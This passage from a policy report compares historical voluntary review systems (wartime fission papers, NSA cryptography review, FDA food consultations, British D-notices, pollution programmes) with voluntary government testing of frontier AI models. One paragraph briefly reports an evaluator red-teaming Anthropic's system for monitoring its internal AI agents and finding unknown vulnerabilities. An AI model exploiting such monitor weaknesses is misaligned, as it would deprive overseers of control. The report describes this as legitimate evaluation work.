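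The system also survived a serious attack by a prime minister. In 1967 Harold Wilson accused the Daily Express of breaching two D-notices with a story about official access to private telegrams. An inquiry found against the government, which rejected the findings on the article. The committee's secretary resigned, but the press and the government kept the system.

A system designed this way can still lapse. Australia had a similar one during the Cold War, but it fell into disuse as trust between the government and the media declined. Australian officials have recently shown interest in the British version, and Dodds briefed them in November 2022, according to QOSHE's *Lifting the secrecy around plans to censor journalists* (2026).

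### The charge of self-censorship

Powerbase's *Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Notice System*, an article on a wiki run by critics of official propaganda, calls the notices "a voluntary system of press censorship". It points out that the guidelines remind editors of possible legal penalties. On this view, editors who can legally refuse may still comply to be safe. The committee's vice-chair, a journalist, used similar language in 2014 when he praised the media's "good level of self-censorship" over sensitive personal information.

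Readers can rarely judge what editors leave out, because the conversations are confidential and freedom of information law does not cover the committee. In 2025 a journalist investigated how British intelligence had gathered evidence against two men accused of spying for China. The failure to prosecute them was already of considerable public interest. The secretary advised against describing any of the agencies' methods. The journalist agreed after a second draft, and the article was never published. The advice may have protected valuable methods, but the public cannot tell whether the story would also have embarrassed the agencies.

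## What made voluntary review last or fail

A voluntary review can last as an institution, with staff, meetings and people who still ask its advice, or it can keep affecting what gets released. British defence notices have survived for more than a century, but they repeatedly stopped affecting coverage of a story once foreign media had published it. The fission committee worked for only about five years, but it kept important results out of print throughout the war. A government that wants to keep a dangerous AI model from attackers needs a review that prevents release, as the committee prevented publication. If the government mainly wants information and a chance to suggest repairs, the defence notices are a better example to follow.

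How long a voluntary review lasted is much easier to measure than its effect, because nobody can observe what people would have released without the review. For example, the FDA's questions led one company to find unexpected DNA in its tomato, but the public files do not show how many unsafe foods, if any, the consultations kept off the market.

### Six systems compared

In this table, a penalty "behind the scenes" is anything a participant might fear even though no law punishes refusal.

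| | Fission papers, 1940–45 | Cryptography papers, from 1981 | Engineered foods, from 1994 | British defence notices, from 1912 | UK AISI and CAISI testing, from 2023 | US framework for AI, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A committee of scientists | The NSA | The FDA | A secretary who serves officials and media | The two institutes | The NSA and other agencies |
| What triggers review | An editor has doubts about a paper | An author sends a manuscript | A developer plans to sell a food | An editor or official raises a story | A company offers a model | A closed model is very good at hacking |
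| Time limit | None | A "prompt" reply | None binding; 8.2 months on average, 1995–2004 | None for news; seven-week target for books | None published; often days | Up to 30 days before partners get the model |
| Reward for taking part | Credit from the original date | The NSA's comments | A letter that buyers want | Quick advice that may protect lives | Specialist testing | Goodwill and a say in choosing partners |
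| Penalty behind the scenes | Wartime opinion | Possible trouble over grants | Lawsuits and action against unsafe food | Prosecution or injunction | Bad publicity; pressure from Washington | Export controls and lost contracts |
| Control point | Journals | None that held | Grain traders and food companies | British newsrooms | The developer's servers | The developer's servers |
| Share of producers covered | Nearly all American physicists | Perhaps half the field's papers at first | Nearly all developers | Main British media, but not social media companies | Leading American developers, with gaps | Probably three companies |
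| When outsiders published | A Paris paper ended the 1939 attempt; by 1940 most rivals were silent | One internet post ended the secrecy of Merkle's paper | Other foods on sale did not weaken the review | Advice lapsed once a story was widely known | Testing and repairs continued | No known change |

The four older systems differ in almost every way, so they are too few to show what made voluntary review last or fail. They also lasted long enough to leave good records. Voluntary systems that collapsed within months probably left few records, so a search for precedents will overrepresent the systems that lasted.

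### Evidence from pollution programmes

Research on voluntary environmental programmes has much larger samples and can compare firms that joined with firms that did not. The best-known study concerns Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. Public opinion had turned against the industry, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. But each firm set its own targets and graded its own progress, and the association never expelled a member for falling short.

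King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. A plant's total was

*E* = Σ *w*ₓ*e*ₓ

where *e*ₓ is the number of pounds of chemical *x* that the plant released and *w*ₓ is the weight for its toxicity. They then estimated *E\**, the total they would expect from a plant of that size in that line of business. The difference *E* − *E\** shows whether a plant was dirtier or cleaner than its peers.

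Firms that joined were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more for their size and type. After joining, they did not cut pollution faster than non-members. In two statistical models they improved more slowly, though the difference disappeared in a stricter test that compared each firm with its own earlier record. The study therefore gives weak evidence that membership did harm and no evidence that it helped. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and without non-members to compare against, the association could have claimed that fall as its own success.

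Other voluntary environmental programmes had small benefits. Morgenstern and Pizer, in *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, draw on studies of seven programmes on three continents and conclude that deep cuts in pollution need mandatory rules. Their article in the magazine Resources (2007) puts the effects between zero and 28%, and typically near 5% for energy and climate programmes. The largest effect came from 33/50, an American programme on toxic chemicals, but that result is uncertain because a later study left out two chemicals that a treaty already restricted and found that participants' emissions had risen.

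The most useful finding for AI is that generous rewards brought in many more participants but did little to increase what each one did. Denmark, for example, refunded nearly all of a carbon tax to energy-intensive firms that signed an efficiency agreement, and made them repay the money if they broke it. Emissions fell by 2% to 8%. Recruiting more firms still increases the total reduction. If a programme cuts each participant's emissions by 5%, total emissions fall by 4.5% when participants account for 90% of emissions, and by 1% when they account for 20%.

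Some studies of voluntary environmental programmes report poor results. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) describes George Mason University research on more than 30,000 firms, in which participants in voluntary programmes did worse than non-participants. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2014) found "severe limits" to programmes like the Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track.

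### Free-riding and selection

Free-riding means sharing in a benefit without contributing to it. Nash observes in a study of trade associations' environmental codes that firms can enjoy much of what an association achieves without joining. If government testing prevented an AI disaster, every developer would escape the harsh laws that might have followed, even those that had never submitted a model. An open-weight developer can also win customers while a competitor waits for review, and it benefits when defenders use the competitor's model to fix software that everybody runs.

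A voluntary programme's effect is hard to measure because the firms that join differ from those that stay out. In one form of this selection, called adverse selection, poor performers join to improve their image. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats adverse selection as a basic challenge for such programmes. Members may also make little effort after joining, since outsiders cannot easily tell. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen" and add that a firm could cite its membership in court after an accident, as seed companies can cite the FDA's letter.

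A voluntary programme can also look more effective than it is because of who joins. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that accidental toxic releases declined on average at facilities that had committed to police themselves, but the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records. Regulators reduced their scrutiny of self-policing facilities, which was reasonable for those with clean records but risky for the rest.

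The companies that submit AI models for review are among the richest and best known in the field, with the largest safety teams and the most to lose from a scandal. If their models are harder to misuse than those of developers outside the review, the review may not be the reason.

### Explanations that do not fit every case

Authors and editors cooperated with the fission committee even though it had no legal power over them, so cooperation doesn't always depend on a government threat. Such a threat is still the obvious explanation for why AI companies cooperated in 2026. That explanation also fits the FDA, which can act against an unsafe food, and the NSA's paper review, which faded without a legal threat behind it.

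Threats may also produce shallow compliance. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep promises to regulate themselves when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep promises made without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of violations were significantly less likely to follow through. Regulators may have threatened the firms they already distrusted, which would explain part of the result. Still, the study suggests that a government gains more from frequent inspection than from warnings like the one the Commerce Department gave developers in July.

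One government can also disrupt another's voluntary review by pressuring developers. In October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models before release, but had since reversed that decision (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The request probably explains at least some of the missed tests in September. UK AISI still had its staff, expertise and relations with the companies, but it could not replace the lost access to models.

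Market demand explains the food consultations better than it explains any other case. It cannot explain why editors ask for advice on a story, since readers do not insist on it, and in cryptography demand worked against the controls. Demand also does not make a review thorough. Seed buyers wanted the FDA's letter but showed little interest in whether the agency had received all the data it asked for, so demand kept the agency busy but did little to make its reviews more effective.

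Narrow scope and speed don't consistently help voluntary review last. The defence notices are narrow and the secretary usually answers quickly, but the NSA's review was also narrow and authors still lost interest. The fission system grew to cover many other fields and held some papers for years, and the FDA kept nearly every developer despite its slow reviews. Delay seems to be tolerable when competitors are also waiting or when another compulsory step takes just as long, but usually neither is true for a closed AI developer.

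Trust affects whether people consult the reviewer. Physicists and British editors mostly trusted their reviewers, while many cryptographers did not. Yet the Paris group published even though the physicists of 1939 knew and respected each other.

Control of distribution comes closest to explaining why some voluntary reviews had a lasting effect. The fission papers stayed secret only once the main journals were cooperating and most foreign rivals had stopped publishing, whereas one person outside Xerox was enough to release Merkle's paper. The exception is the Snowden affair, when the British secretary's advice reached The New York Times through The Guardian. Trust can sometimes extend a review's influence a little beyond the channels its participants control, at least where editors want to avoid endangering someone.

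A review system can survive without such control. The two older systems still running are useful to participants and place a fairly small burden on them, and participants can disagree with the reviewer without causing a crisis. To keep affecting releases, a reviewer needs either to reach nearly everyone who could release the same thing or to pursue a benefit that does not depend on those others, such as removing an allergen from one company's corn.

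### How the American AI review compares

The framework's burden on a company is light by FDA standards, since the government has at most 30 days, but the company also gets little in return. It gets no certificate that customers are known to want. It may get a say in choosing trusted partners, who could benefit from early access. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a briefing by the law firm Fenwick, calls the criteria for becoming a partner a "still-undefined competitive consideration". A bank or software company might therefore want the system to continue even if the developers no longer did.

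The penalty for refusing review, export controls, is stronger than in any of the older peacetime systems, because Commerce has already taken two models off the market. It will probably keep the leading companies in the review for as long as they believe officials would use it again. It is less reliable at making them candid, because a company that fears export controls has a reason to volunteer nothing beyond what officials request.

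The choice of reviewer adds to this problem because the NSA, which decides which models qualify, has the same conflict of interest that worried cryptographers. CAISSI is nominally more detached. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department, although a White House office now has CAISSI's staff report to it informally.

The September accord, which also covers Meta and Nvidia, resembles Responsible Care in its focus on procedures. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a plan built on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Responsible Care specified what procedures firms should have but let them decide how much pollution to cut. The accord's outside auditors improve on self-grading, provided they can report bad results to someone with the power to act.

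American nuclear operators had such an arrangement. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects its members' plants. The institute twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* finds that the more effective programmes generally have outside coercion, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. Frontier AI has few leading companies, as nuclear power did, but they compete much harder than regulated utilities, and no American regulator has clear legal authority to stop an unsafe model.

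### Where the analogies break

Copying model weights costs almost nothing, and each copy works as well as the original. A person who downloads a capable model can use it the same day on rented hardware. By contrast, a German physicist who read in 1940 that carbon absorbed few neutrons would still have needed very pure graphite, tonnes of uranium and years of work. A farmer with unapproved seed needs land and a season, and someone may notice the crop. A model also stays useful until people have a better one, whereas news stories become less interesting with time.

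The results from voluntary pollution programs transfer badly to keeping a capability from attackers. The air gets cleaner if nine firms in ten cut their emissions, but attackers can still get the capability if one developer in ten releases a comparable model. Suppose each of *n* developers independently withholds its weights with probability *p*. The probability that all of them do is *pⁿ*. With *p* at 90%, that is about 59% for five developers and 35% for ten. A shared norm could improve these odds, but the first release makes every later one easier to justify.

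Repairing a model makes its own users safer, even if other models go unreviewed. A voluntary review that covers only some models can therefore still help improve safeguards and prevent accidents.

Voluntary review of AI models has one advantage over several of the older cases, which is that a government has relatively few developers to persuade before publication. Copying a model is easy, but training a leading one is so expensive that only a small number of developers can do it. In 1989 anyone with Merkle's paper could have posted it, and many more people could write such papers than can train a frontier model. However, some of the most important AI developers are in China, and American officials have little to offer or threaten them with.

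### Possible changes to the review

A firm deadline would let a company release its model on a known date unless officials explained in writing why they needed longer. The present 30-day maximum does not do this, because the early-access stage that follows has no time limit. The FDA's experience supports a deadline, since its reviews of seed companies' crops became much slower even though the cases were no harder. A closed AI developer could not tolerate the delays that seed companies did.

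A deadline would make the delay predictable but wouldn't improve the tests. UK AISI's most productive work with OpenAI took months, and CAISI found its two flaws in ChatGPT Agent only after release. Testers could save time by starting before the model is finished. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators continuous, employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In a pilot in March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A later six-day investigation at OpenAI was less satisfactory because the evaluators could not question the model involved. If testers had good access during development, the 14 days that some industry officials wanted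 might be enough for the final check, but nobody has tried combining the two.

Publishing the criteria would most help the developers that the White House left out of its meetings. The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) notes the main objection, that sophisticated adversaries could learn what the government checks. But officials could publish the criteria and still keep the test questions secret. The FDA and the British committee both publish their guidance, and both systems have lasted, though this doesn't show that they lasted because of it.

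Responsible Care suggests that published standards are not enough, because its codes were public and its members still improved no faster than other firms. King and Lenox argue that a programme needs "informed outsiders" who can examine each firm. For AI, that means publishing some results as well as the standards. Charnock and colleagues propose detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would state whether the removals affected the conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board and, if that failed, to a government body. Similar reports on government tests would make it harder for officials to soften a finding unnoticed.

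Giving defenders access from the first day has more direct evidence behind it, because Project Glasswing's partners used early access to find software flaws, and no other form of early access has a known benefit as large. The government could start with a few organisations that write widely used software and can ship fixes quickly, then add others as testing proceeds. Sharing a model before testing is complete is a security risk. It would also make being chosen as a partner more commercially valuable, so the selection criteria would need to be public too. Otherwise a company might seek the status mainly to get ahead of its competitors.

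Open-weight developers that want a test may not know whether they can ask for one, and an optional track would make clear that they can. A developer could submit the exact file it planned to publish, and testers would have a short, fixed period to examine it. They would then issue a letter identifying the file and listing what they had examined. By one count, six products had used the FDA's simpler meetings for genome-edited plants, which suggests that a light procedure can attract smaller developers.

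This evidence better supports the claim that developers would take part in voluntary review than the claim that review would have an effect. Careful developers would probably join first, and a letter could help developers hide problems, as Responsible Care did for its members, especially if customers read it as approval. The testers should therefore state bad results plainly and limit the letter's scope where data are missing, as the FDA did with the leaves and stalks of one company's corn. Businesses and government buyers would have to want the letter, so Amazon and Nvidia, which sell to both, are the most likely to apply. Moonshot has less reason to apply, and officials would probably still have to test its models in the days between launch and when the weights are published.
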